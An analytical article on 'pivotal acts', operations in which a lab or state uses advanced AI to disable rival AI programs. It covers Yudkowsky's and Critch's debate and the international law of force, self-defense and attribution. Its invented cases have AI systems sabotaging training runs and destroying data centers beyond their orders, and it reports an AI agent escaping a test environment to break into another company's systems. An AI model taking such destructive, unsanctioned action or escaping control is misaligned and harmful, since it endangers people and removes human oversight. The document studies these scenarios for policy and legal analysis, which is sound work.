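# How states might retaliate against a unilateral AI operation to halt rival AI programs

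## What kind of operation is meant, and who might carry it out?

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single action, taken with powerful AI, meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. In the usual scenario, one company or government is the first to develop very advanced AI and uses it to shut down everyone else's systems by hacking, wrecking hardware or making threats. No such operation is publicly known. Most of the debate has been among AI researchers, who ask whether an AI could do this and whether its makers could trust it to. But a country whose AI program had been shut down would still have an army and a foreign ministry, and its government would have to decide how to use them.

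Companies build the most capable AI models by training them, which takes months of computation on many thousands of specialized chips (GPUs, or graphics processing units) in large data centers. Much of this happens inside private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. An attack on a private lab would therefore harm a state too. In this section, "victim state" means the state whose AI program, public or private, is attacked, and "home state" means the state from whose territory the attacking company or AI system operates.

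### The argument for a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" caught on around 2020 and 2021, according to a recollection in the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. It was originally defined as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, to keep people from applying it to every useful project. It later came to mean a good action that "flips the gameboard". The standard is still high. In a discussion of whether to *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one view was that destroying the world's chip factories would not count, because things would be different ten years later but not obviously better. The reply was that anyone who expected AI to kill everybody within six months to two years would call ten extra years pivotal.

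The best-known argument that somebody must carry out such an operation is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people in every domain. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. His argument starts from alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. He thinks nobody is on course to solve it in time, and he expects AI to kill everyone if it isn't solved.

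GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the powerful developers hold back, he argues, they only delay the danger, unless progress in chips and software stops worldwide. Building a system that is safe because it is weak doesn't help either, since Facebook's AI laboratory (his example) will build the strong one six months later. He concludes that the first developer to get there has to use its AI for one very large task that keeps the others from finishing theirs.

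His stand-in for that task is "burn all GPUs". He does not recommend it, and he considers it needlessly hard to get right, since tiny machines would have to find and destroy every GPU in a complicated open world. He chose it because it mildly overestimates the power the real act would take, and because he thinks every real candidate lies outside what people will discuss politely. He also denies that a weak, safe tool could stop every other developer. If one could, he argues, people could already stop them without waiting for better AI. They can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as strong as the people who would try to stop them. He concludes that the job needs a system powerful enough to be dangerous in itself.

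The numbers here are guesses, and he offers no derivation for them, but his reasoning only requires that rivals follow fairly closely. If it is right, the governments targeted would face an operation that has to reach everywhere, because one surviving program could defeat its purpose, and that has to last. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people whose chips have burned will make new ones. The plan therefore has to include stopping them indefinitely and against their will, which makes it closer to an occupation without soldiers than to a raid.

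### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had been arguing against this line of thought since April 2022, when he published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe project leaves all the others running, one of them will probably go wrong eventually. But he rejects the conclusion that a lab should use its own AI to shut the others down by force.

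He counts several things as force: breaking into competitors' systems and destroying their data, sending small robots to destroy hardware without directly harming anyone, flooding the public with AI-generated campaigns to get competitors shut down by law, or demonstrating some frightening power and then bargaining with it. Invading other people's property is threatening even when humans do it, and putting an AGI in charge adds the worry that the system is deceptive or has goals its makers don't understand.

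His more original point is that the harm begins long before the act. A lab with this plan must hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. As those people talk and change jobs, other labs learn that a competitor is willing to cross their boundaries. They begin to fear for their hardware and even their own safety, and they race to develop the technology first. Inside the first lab, pressure builds to use the technology quickly, before anyone can shut the lab down or put up a defense. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), which answers Yudkowsky directly, Critch adds that the plan requires staff willing to violate property law and state borders, and that a chief executive who employs such people has to wonder whether one of them will leave with the AI on a thumb drive and turn it on the company.

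His alternative is for a company to show influential outsiders surprising things it has built, which he expects to happen well before AGI. Seeing things they had not believed possible, the outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. He later called this a pivotal process, in which many institutions and states each do part of the work, so that no single actor changes the whole world at once. His example is a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

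Yudkowsky raised good questions in the comments about who would run the pulse devices, who would watch every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary, and that a vague proposal only sounds milder. Their positions are closer than the tone suggests. Critch's April post supports developing the means to destroy hardware in emergencies, including when an irresponsible nation is building AGI unsafely. He objects to AI labs planning such action. Who carries it out would matter to a victim state, because action by a broad group of governments under agreed rules would look very different from an ambush by one company. But under either plan, a government may refuse and lose its chips anyway.

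The two men disagree most about whether governments will listen in time. One commenter on Critch's April post called this the biggest crux and complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Neither side has much evidence, and both are reasoning from a general sense of how institutions behave.

Critch wrote mainly about frightened labs, while Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) considers frightened governments. Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks the search for one decisive act is misguided, because AI that works as intended can lower the risk in many smaller ways, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating the danger convincingly. He also argues that a lab with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see this as a threat to their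 existence. He believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond.

This is thin evidence about how states behave. Christiano states most of his disagreements without argument, and he acknowledges that someone who knew more about government might judge differently. Still, it takes no special expertise to infer that whoever burned a state's chips could burn anything else it has. The victim state would be reacting to that power as well as to the damage.

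Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has since moved toward treaties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's preference for an internationally coordinated halt, with the monitoring and legal systems built in advance. But commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) were still disputing Yudkowsky's claims one by one, including whether humans could check an AI's plan for a pivotal act before letting it proceed.

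### Who might do it

Yudkowsky and Critch mostly had in mind a private lab carrying out the operation. Critch reported in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, and nothing made public since shows that any of them has adopted it. Their capabilities have grown, however. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with major gains in cybersecurity among other fields, and that the company's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. In the same report, an Anthropic researcher puts the danger above 10% within the next decade and says there is not yet a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Someone who believes that has a motive to stop other people's projects, but the lab employees who spoke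 up that summer asked for a slowdown that everyone would join. A small group inside a company might also carry out a pivotal act without management knowing, which is roughly Critch's thumb-drive worry but with the action aimed at outsiders.

A government could also carry out such an operation, and with more resources. In one of the four futures Barnett and Scher describe, a US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They rate its risk of war as high and list breaking international norms among its drawbacks. They also rate the risk of war as high in a world where states restrain one another by threatening sabotage, the situation that a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would deliberately create.

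American writers also imagine their own country as the target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the leading US labs are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, above all by the Chinese Communist Party, and asserts that the party has almost certainly penetrated all of them. Whether or not that is true of every lab, officials who believe it will already suspect the party when a training run fails.

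The remaining possibility is an AI that goes beyond its instructions. Nobody orders an attack, but a system told to protect the company's lead or test a network's defenses does far more than intended. This was easier to dismiss before 2026. *AI Security and Loss of Control* (MINT Research, 2026) recounts how the escape of AI models that year led to calls for tighter control of the companies that build them. Such a case is awkward for the victim state because the home state may sincerely say that no human decided to do this, and the victim may have no good way to check.

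### Three invented cases

The following cases are illustrations. None of them describes a real event or a forecast.

- Case A: a private lab's AI secretly spoils a training run in another country. The foreign developer loses months of work and several hundred million dollars. Nothing suffers physical damage.
- Case B: a government's AI destroys 30,000 chips at a foreign data center. The operation also causes a blackout, in which 12 people die.
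- Case C: a private lab's AI attacks twelve sites in several countries at once. It disables nine. Three survive.

Cases A and C leave open whether the lab ordered the operation or the AI exceeded its orders, because the victim would probably not know at first either. Case A is the hardest to call an attack, because it causes large financial losses but destroys no buildings. In Case B, people die and a government is behind the operation. Only Case C looks like an attempted pivotal act in the full sense, because it targets everyone at once. It also creates several victim states, with different losses and different allies.

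Hitting nine of twelve targets would be a major success for an air force, but a pivotal act that stopped nine of twelve rival programs may well fail, because the other three could carry on and the nine could start to rebuild. There is reason to expect misses, since the attacker has to find every serious program, including any that a government has hidden, and deal with spare chips and backup copies. Practice would help, but rehearsing on real targets would reveal the plan. Yudkowsky himself notes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, "because people will notice".

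Discovery after partial success threatens peace more than complete success, continued secrecy or outright failure would. The victim has suffered a real injury and can still respond, because an operation against AI programs leaves its armed forces largely intact. If the operation succeeds completely, and the attacker has the overwhelming power that the argument assumes, the victim states may have no effective response. If it stays secret, they have nobody to retaliate against; the engineers in Case A might spend a year blaming their own software. If it fails outright, the victim has a warning and a grievance but little damage, and its leaders can take their time deciding what to do.

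The victim also has reason to hurry, because an attacker that wanted every rival program gone may try again, perhaps within days and perhaps by means of a better system. The first attempt showed that the attacker's reach has limits, which makes retaliation look less hopeless. A government with a surviving site might guard it, move it, or push it to work faster with less care for safety, and the operation was supposed to prevent that last choice. In Case C, the countries that lost everything will also wonder whether the owners of the three surviving sites were lucky or complicit.

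## Would it count as an act of war?

Politicians in the targeted state might well call the operation an act of war. That phrase is now used mainly in politics and domestic law, for instance in insurance policies that exclude war damage, and international lawyers seldom need it. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced "war" as a tool of policy. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids them to use "force" against one another. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that this ban is wider. A single missile strike can violate it even if no state declares war.

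Lawyers would ask four narrower questions about the operation: whether it breached the victim's sovereignty, whether it was a prohibited intervention (coercion in the victim's own affairs), whether it was a use of force, and whether it was an armed attack, which allows the victim to use force in self-defense. The bar generally rises from one question to the next. Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* (2026) describes them as concentric circles, in which every armed attack is also a use of force, every use of force an intervention, and every intervention a breach of sovereignty.

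These rules bind states, but private labs carry out the operations in Cases A and C. Whether a state is legally responsible for such a lab's actions is a separate question, so we will assume for now that the home state is responsible in all three cases.

Much of the legal thinking about digital attacks goes back to the Tallinn Manual, which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second in 2017. It is not legally binding, but many governments have borrowed from it. The manual still seems relevant to operations that use AI, judging by a recent workshop of specialists. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that several participants thought AI makes cyber operations larger and harder to detect without producing new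 kinds of harm. Others were less sure that this would remain true.

### Sovereignty and intervention

Sovereignty means a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers on it. Governments disagree about whether breaking into those computers is enough to violate it. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three camps. France and the 55 states of the African Union hold that any unauthorized access by another state is a violation. Most Western governments require an effect, such as physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on intervention in other states' affairs. The United States has avoided committing itself and says only that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances".

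Kurosaki attributes these differences to self-interest. Britain and the United States hack extensively abroad, and their own intelligence agencies would be in breach of a strict rule. States that are mostly targets of hacking prefer the strict rule. China and Russia also appeal to sovereignty, though they are accused of some of the largest intrusions on record.

In Case A, the secretly spoiled training run, the answer depends on whose run it was. France could complain of a breach of sovereignty as soon as the AI got in, while a British victim would have no sovereignty claim by its own government's account. A government that looks for effects would have to argue that the spoiled run was a loss of functionality, even though the data center still works and only its product is worthless. Kurosaki thinks this test works poorly for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training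 data, because the harm may stay hidden in the model for months or years. Case A is a little easier because the developer has already lost the run, but someone still has to show that a bug didn't cause the failure.

That position is awkward for a country whose official AI plan describes its computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". Kurosaki expects such pressures to push customary law (rules that states follow because they accept them as binding) toward the French view. A government that had just lost a major training run might well change its position faster than customary law changes.

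Cases B and C would breach sovereignty under both the French view and the effects-based one, at least if the nine sites in Case C stay down for more than a short time.

Intervention is harder to establish than the word suggests. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that intervention means coercing a state on matters it is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Kurosaki argues that covertly poisoning training data doesn't do this, because the victim's government remains free to choose any policy. But a pivotal act is meant to take a choice away. A government whose data centers have been disabled can still adopt any AI policy, though it can't carry out the ones that need data centers. If the attacker also threatens to destroy anything the victim rebuilds, the coercion is plain. Of the three cases, coercion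 is hardest to show in Case A, because the victim doesn't know that anyone is putting pressure on it.

### Use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, but the Charter doesn't define force. *Use of force*, by CCDCOE, the Estonian center behind the Tallinn Manual, notes that the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban to economic coercion. Physical harm is at the core of the rule, and the argument is about how much else it covers.

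The main legal test comes from the Nicaragua case. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that arming and training them was a use of force, while merely funding them was not. To decide when force is grave enough to be an armed attack, it looked to "scale and effects", roughly how large the operation was and what harm it did. The Tallinn experts also applied this standard to the lower category, so that a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

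Comparison with a bomb settles the easy cases. For the rest, the experts listed factors that governments were likely to weigh:

- how severe the harm is, how soon it appears and how directly it follows from the operation;
- how deeply the operation intruded, and whether anyone can measure its effects;
- whether it was military in character, and how closely a state was involved;
- whether acts of that type are generally lawful, as espionage and economic pressure usually are.

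Severity is the only factor that can decide by itself whether the operation counts as an act of war. The list of factors is open-ended, and experts and governments have added others, such as the nature of the target.

Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) surveyed governments' statements on this question in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (*jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force). They found that many states had adopted the scale-and-effects test and none had objected to it. Schmitt is not neutral, since he directed the Tallinn project and proposed the original factors in the 1990s, but the official statements they quote support the finding. They also acknowledge that governments choose different factors from the list, so there is no agreed way to apply the test.

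Case B is a use of force on any of these views, because a state's operation destroyed equipment and killed people. Iran's armed forces have said that the ban protects vital infrastructure whether its owner is public or private, so a company's ownership of the data center would not matter to them. Even if no one had died, Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, would be a close precedent. The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013).

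It is more doubtful that financial loss counts as a use of force. The Dutch government says it cannot rule out that a cyber operation with a very serious economic impact would qualify. The Danish government takes a similar view and gives the example of an operation that makes a state's financial system malfunction. Norway says more definitely that sabotage of the banking system may qualify, and France thinks economic damage can even amount to an armed attack. Few other governments have addressed the question directly. Buchan thinks this reading is too broad, because the rule against force exists to stop violence and other rules can deal with economic harm. Schmitt and Pakkam also warn that if a cyber operation counts as force because of the economic damage it does, it becomes hard to explain why trade sanctions that do equal damage don't. That would be a problem for any victim that planned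 to respond with sanctions.

More governments, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and Singapore, accept loss of function, where machines stop working without being physically damaged. Buchan agrees and would add operations that modify or delete data. He also thinks the harm must be serious before Article 2(4) applies, but other scholars dispute that any minimum exists.

Case A probably falls short of a use of force, because one developer losing several hundred million dollars is much less serious than a national banking system in trouble. A lawyer could use Buchan's point about data to argue that ruining a model is a form of destruction, but would still have to persuade people that it was serious enough. The German government has observed that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations so far fall outside the ban on force, and most lawyers would probably say the same of Case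 A.

Case C depends on what "disabled" means. If the AI burned out the hardware at nine sites, it used force. If it locked the operators out of working machines, whether it used force depends on how long the outage lasts and what else depended on those sites. Norway lists digital sabotage of private power or telecommunications networks as a possible use of force, and a government could plausibly make the same claim about large AI data centers. American policy already leans that way. According to Kurosaki, an executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to treat the cyber defense of AI systems as a matter of critical national infrastructure.

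### If nobody meant to use force

In Cases A and C, the AI may have exceeded its orders. Most writers who have considered the point say that a state can't break Article 2(4) by accident, and the usual view is that it must have intended to use force against the state it hit. Buchan argues instead that the rule concerns effects, so a state breaks it when its conduct causes harm of the relevant kind and a reasonable state would have expected that harm. On his view, neither good intentions nor careful precautions excuse a state if the harm was still foreseeable.

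Part of his evidence comes from 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China called this a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". He also finds that no government's published statement on cyber operations makes intent a requirement, and that Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". This evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because China never cited the ban on force, and a government that leaves intent out of a policy paper hasn't necessarily decided that it is irrelevant.

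If Buchan is right, a state has a poor defense if it claims that its AI acted by itself. He imagines a state sending software to copy data from a foreign network, and the software deciding by itself to delete files or shut systems down. He would hold the state responsible if it released the software without being reasonably confident about how it would behave. As far as he understood, AI could not yet make such decisions by itself, but it has now come close. According to Just Security, in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and took roughly 17,600 actions in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that deployed a similar agent today could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen a breakout.

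The point also undermines the picture of concentric circles, in which every use of force is also an intervention. Intervention requires coercion, which is usually thought to require intent, so on Buchan's view an AI's unplanned attack could be a use of force without being an intervention. He adds that governments often prefer to settle genuine mistakes through diplomacy, whatever the law would let them claim.

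### Armed attack

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and most governments that have addressed the question for cyber operations agree. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

The United States denies that the gap exists. In its view, any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense, as long as the response is necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this position on cyber operations, and they call it an outlier. The position matters here because so many of the leading labs are American. If the victim in Case B or C were the United States, its lawyers would only have to show that the operation was a use of force. If the operation came from American territory, the victims could cite the U.S. position to defend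 their own retaliation.

Classifying an operation isn't easy even when the facts are fairly clear. The experts who agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack, even though they had three years to write their manual. A cabinet would have to decide much faster and with worse information.

Case B goes further than Stuxnet because 12 people died, and most lawyers would probably call it an armed attack. A skeptic could object that the deaths were indirect, since the attack destroyed chips and people died later because of the blackout. Norway treats directness as a factor, and the United States asks whether a cyber operation "proximately" caused the harm. Australia's test, which asks whether the harm could reasonably be expected, is easier for the victim state to meet. A scenario in CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* counts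 deaths among hospital patients as a foreseeable result of an outage. If no engineer would have predicted the blackout in Case B, the deaths would count for much less, and the case would look more like Stuxnet.

Lawyers would disagree about Case C. Singapore has said that a long outage of its critical infrastructure might be an armed attack even if nothing is physically destroyed, and Ireland and Italy have said similar things about large enough disruptions. France makes an exception for effects that are limited or reversible, so under the French view, a victim that could restore its sites from backups within a week would have a weak claim. The Dutch government acknowledges that there is no international consensus about cyberattacks that cause no deaths or destruction.

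Much might then depend on the wider economy. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that made the New York Stock Exchange crash would be an armed attack. Some thought financial loss was the wrong kind of damage, and others thought a catastrophe on that scale should qualify. Because so much of the American stock market rests on expectations about AI, the loss of several major data centers at once could cause such a crash. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, doubted that purely financial losses could be an armed attack, but thought the case for calling them one would be clearer if the victim's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

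A victim with several damaged sites could also count the damage together. France, Singapore and NATO all accept that a series of smaller cyber operations can amount to an armed attack if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out. Just Security notes that the doctrine is still contested, and that AI agents make it harder to apply because each may leave different traces. In Case C, the fact that the operations happened at the same time would help the victims make this argument. A country that lost only one small site could also join in, since the Charter allows states to defend an attacked state that asks for help.

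Case A isn't an armed attack even on the French view. France requires considerable economic damage, and gives the example of an operation that paralyzes whole parts of the country's activity. But repeated operations could add up here too. If the victim found that the same attacker had spoiled ten training runs over two years, its lawyers would have a much better argument that it had suffered an armed attack than after the first.

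### What the victim could lawfully do

| Response | What must have happened first | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Nothing unlawful | Unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats | The act must not break any obligation |
| Countermeasures | A state broke international law | Breaking an obligation owed to that state, for example by disrupting some of its computer systems | No force, on the majority view; proportionate; meant to bring the other state back into compliance; reversible where possible; normally after a demand to stop |
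| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, whoever caused it | Protective acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as temporarily cutting off foreign systems | Must be the only way; must not seriously harm other states' essential interests; doubtful as a basis for force |
| Self-defense | An armed attack, or on many views an imminent one | Force, by cyber or conventional means | Necessary and proportionate; reported to the UN Security Council |

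In practice, the dispute about sovereignty matters mainly for countermeasures, which a state may take only against another state that has already breached international law. In Case A, France would say that the unauthorized access was a breach and that it could respond in kind. Britain doesn't treat sovereignty as a rule, so it would have to show coercion. If it couldn't, it would be left with retorsion or the narrow plea of necessity, as Kurosaki says of intrusions like this.

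Timing is also a problem. Countermeasures are supposed to make a state stop what it is doing, and most of the Tallinn experts thought in 2013 that a victim can't begin them once the wrong is over. Sabotage of a training run may be over long before anyone notices it. The victim would do better to argue that it is pressing for the compensation it is owed, a purpose the UN's International Law Commission accepts in its articles on state responsibility. In practice, governments also use countermeasures to punish, so the rule is less settled than its wording suggests. The ban on using force as a countermeasure is firmer, although a minority of the experts would have allowed limited force in response to force that fell short of an armed attack.

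Self-defense doesn't have to take the same form as the attack. Poland sensibly points out that an attacker that hardly relies on computers would have little to fear from a cyber response. So the victim in Case B could lawfully respond with bombs if doing so were necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing less would stop the attack, and proportionate if it is no more than defense requires. The victim could do more damage than it suffered if a smaller response would fail, but it wouldn't be entitled to take 12 lives just because it had lost 12.

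Many claims of self-defense would struggle to meet the requirement that force be necessary. In the CCDCOE's power-grid scenario, force is no longer necessary because the victim identifies the attacker only after repairing the damage, when there is no ongoing attack to repel. An attack by AI might be over in minutes, and finding the culprit could take months. A missile launched after that would look like punishment, which the law of self-defense doesn't allow.

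The victim's best answer is that the attack isn't over. This argument is strongest in Case C, where the attacker evidently wanted all twelve sites and missed three. If the attacker's AI is still running and still has access to the victim's networks, a second attempt may be close. The victim would be claiming a right to strike before a second attack, and the attacker may have used much the same argument to justify the first.

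### Could the attacker justify it?

Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent armed attack, but they disagree about what imminent means. The older standard comes from a dispute over the Caroline, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation. Most of the Tallinn experts thought this unworkable for attacks that can arrive in a split second. They preferred to ask whether the other side is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia has adopted this version. The African Union's members call anticipatory self-defense controversial. France accepts it but rejects preventive force against threats that are merely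 possible.

The attacker could fairly argue that this was the last chance to act, since there may be no later moment at which anyone can stop a rival that is about to build a superintelligence. It would have trouble with the other half of the test, which is showing that the rival had committed itself to an attack. A company that is training a model has not committed itself to attacking anybody, and neither has its government. That would change if the rival government had announced that it would use the system to disable its enemies' armed forces. Without something like that, the operation is a preventive attack, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

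The attacker could make a cleverer argument, that it fears an accident in which the rival loses control of its AI and people die all over the world. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that an operation can be an armed attack even if nobody intended the damage, and Buchan reasons similarly about force. So perhaps releasing an uncontrollable AI would itself be an armed attack, and the operation pre-empted it. But the attacker would still have to show that the release was close. It would also have to explain why it needed to hit every program, including those years behind, and why the argument didn't apply to its own AI.

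The plea of necessity looks more promising because it doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong, but its conditions are severe. It covers perils to the international community as well as to a single state, and human extinction would be about as grave as a peril can be. The Court applied the conditions strictly in 1997, when Hungary cited fears for the environment and its drinking water to justify abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The Court replied that fear of a possible peril isn't enough. A distant peril can count as imminent only if it has already been shown to be certain and inevitable.

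Few people working on AI would claim that much. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade above 10% is describing an appalling risk, but not a certain one. Yudkowsky's prediction would come closer if a court accepted it, but a court is unlikely to do so while other experts disagree with him.

The act must also be the only way to meet the peril, so the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Critch would become a legal question. The plea fails if inspections, a treaty or a joint halt might work. The attacker would have to prove that they wouldn't work in time, preferably by showing that it had tried them. A third condition, probably the most embarrassing for the attacker, is that a state can't plead necessity if it helped create the danger. The Court held this against Hungary as well. A home state whose own labs had led the race to build powerful AI would have great difficulty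 meeting this condition.

Even then, the plea may not cover force at all. The International Law Commission rules it out for breaches of the most basic prohibitions in international law, which include at least the ban on aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether it is also ruled out for smaller uses of force. The plea might therefore help the attacker somewhat in Case A, if that operation only breached sovereignty, but very little in Case B. If the plea succeeded, the attacker might still owe compensation for the damage.

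A state might defend the operation by arguing that humanity's survival was at stake. The International Court of Justice came closest to this question in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it declined to say whether a state could lawfully use them in self-defense if its own survival were in danger. That leaves a little room for arguments from survival, but the Court was considering a state under attack, and it never suggested that a state may strike first because of what a rival's technology might do to everyone. The Security Council could make the operation lawful by authorizing it in advance, but the United States and China both have vetoes and AI programs to protect.

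A court might never hear these arguments, since the International Court of Justice can try a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The attacker would mostly have to make its case to other governments. To persuade them that extinction had been close, it would have to show them its evidence, some of which might well show how dangerous its own AI had become.

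## Who answers for it if a private company or its AI did it?

As a rule, a state isn't legally responsible for what private people do. If a French hacker robs a Brazilian bank, Brazil can pursue the hacker but has no legal claim against France, as long as France does what it should to stop him. Private labs carried out the operations in Cases A and C, so the victims would need an exception to this rule to treat either operation as the home state's own act.

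The exceptions are in a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Lawyers use the word "attribution" for the finding that an act counts as a state's own. Four of the articles matter most here:

- Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence agencies.
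- Article 5 covers companies and people whom the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. A security firm that runs a prison is an example.
- Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Case B falls under Article 4 because a government ran the operation. A private lab is not normally an organ of the state, and it exercises no governmental authority when it trains a model. In Cases A and C, lawyers would therefore mostly argue about Article 8 and how much state control is enough to make the state responsible.

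In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice set a strict test for holding a state responsible for the acts of a group it supports. The United States had funded, armed and trained the contras, and had helped choose their targets and plan their operations. The Court still declined to treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. It did hold the United States responsible for the mines laid in Nicaragua's harbors, because the people who laid them worked for an American agency and under its supervision.

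In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. It held that a state answers for an organized armed group if the state has "overall control" of the group. Supplying the group and helping to plan its general military activity can be enough, even if the state doesn't order each act. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The looser test might not cover an AI lab anyway, because a lab is well organized but isn't a militia. For individuals and loosely organized groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

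The victim might do better to look for an instruction from the state, since Article 8 doesn't require control if there was one. A single order given in a closed meeting would be enough, but the victim would have to find out about it.

### Would contracts and security ties be enough?

A leading lab's acts do not become the state's merely because it sells its models to the armed forces, employs people with security clearances and discusses foreign threats with officials every week. According to the Commission's commentary on the articles, even the conduct of a company that a state owns outright counts as the state's only if the company was exercising public powers, or if the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result.

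This would change if parliament licensed a lab to disrupt dangerous AI programs abroad. The lab would probably come under Article 5, and its home state would then answer even for operations that went beyond the license.

Intelligence sharing is a harder case. Suppose the home state's spies had given the lab in Case C the locations of all twelve sites. Under the Nicaragua judgment, helping to choose targets would not make the attack the state's act. But the Court also held the United States responsible for its own assistance to the contras, so a victim could argue that handing over the target list was a separate, lesser wrong.

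Governments can act on suspicions that they couldn't prove in court. Chinese law has obliged organizations to support state intelligence work since 2017. Legally, that duty doesn't prove that the state asked a lab for help, but Americans who believe that the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated every US lab would hardly accept that a Chinese lab had acted alone. Officials in Beijing would probably be just as skeptical about an American lab with military customers.

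### Adopting the operation afterwards

A home government that had nothing to do with the attack could still become responsible for it later by endorsing it. On November 4, 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found that this first attack was not Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state, though Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, then approved the occupation and announced that it would last until the United States handed over the deposed Shah and his property. The Court held that the militants were agents of the Iranian state from that point.

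The Commission distinguishes between endorsing an act and adopting it as one's own. A president who said that the world was safer with nine fewer data centers would give offense but would not necessarily make the home state responsible for the attack. By contrast, if the president said that the nine sites would stay offline until their owners signed a treaty, the home state would be using the lab's attack as its own means of pressure, much as Iran used the hostages.

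This temptation is much stronger after a pivotal act than after ordinary hacking. The home government would find its main rivals' programs disabled without any sacrifice of its own, and it may sincerely believe that those programs were dangerous. To avoid responsibility under Article 11, it would have to avoid taking over the operation, and the victims would want it to help them rebuild.

### If the AI exceeded its orders

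Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its soldiers, intelligence officers and other organs do in an official capacity, even when they break direct orders. The articles were written with people in mind, but it would be odd if a state could escape the rule by giving the job to software. The most natural view is that the AI is equipment, and that whatever it does while an agency is operating it counts as the agency's conduct. On the question of attribution, the government in Case B would therefore gain little by proving that its AI had ignored an instruction to spare the power grid. Whether an unintended act can be a use of force is a separate dispute.

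A state can more easily avoid responsibility for what a private contractor does. In the Commission's view, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party doesn't generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission suggests asking whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If a ministry hired a lab to watch foreign training runs and the lab's AI began disrupting them, lawyers could argue either way. If the ministry had hired the lab to translate documents, the disruption would clearly have gone beyond the mission.

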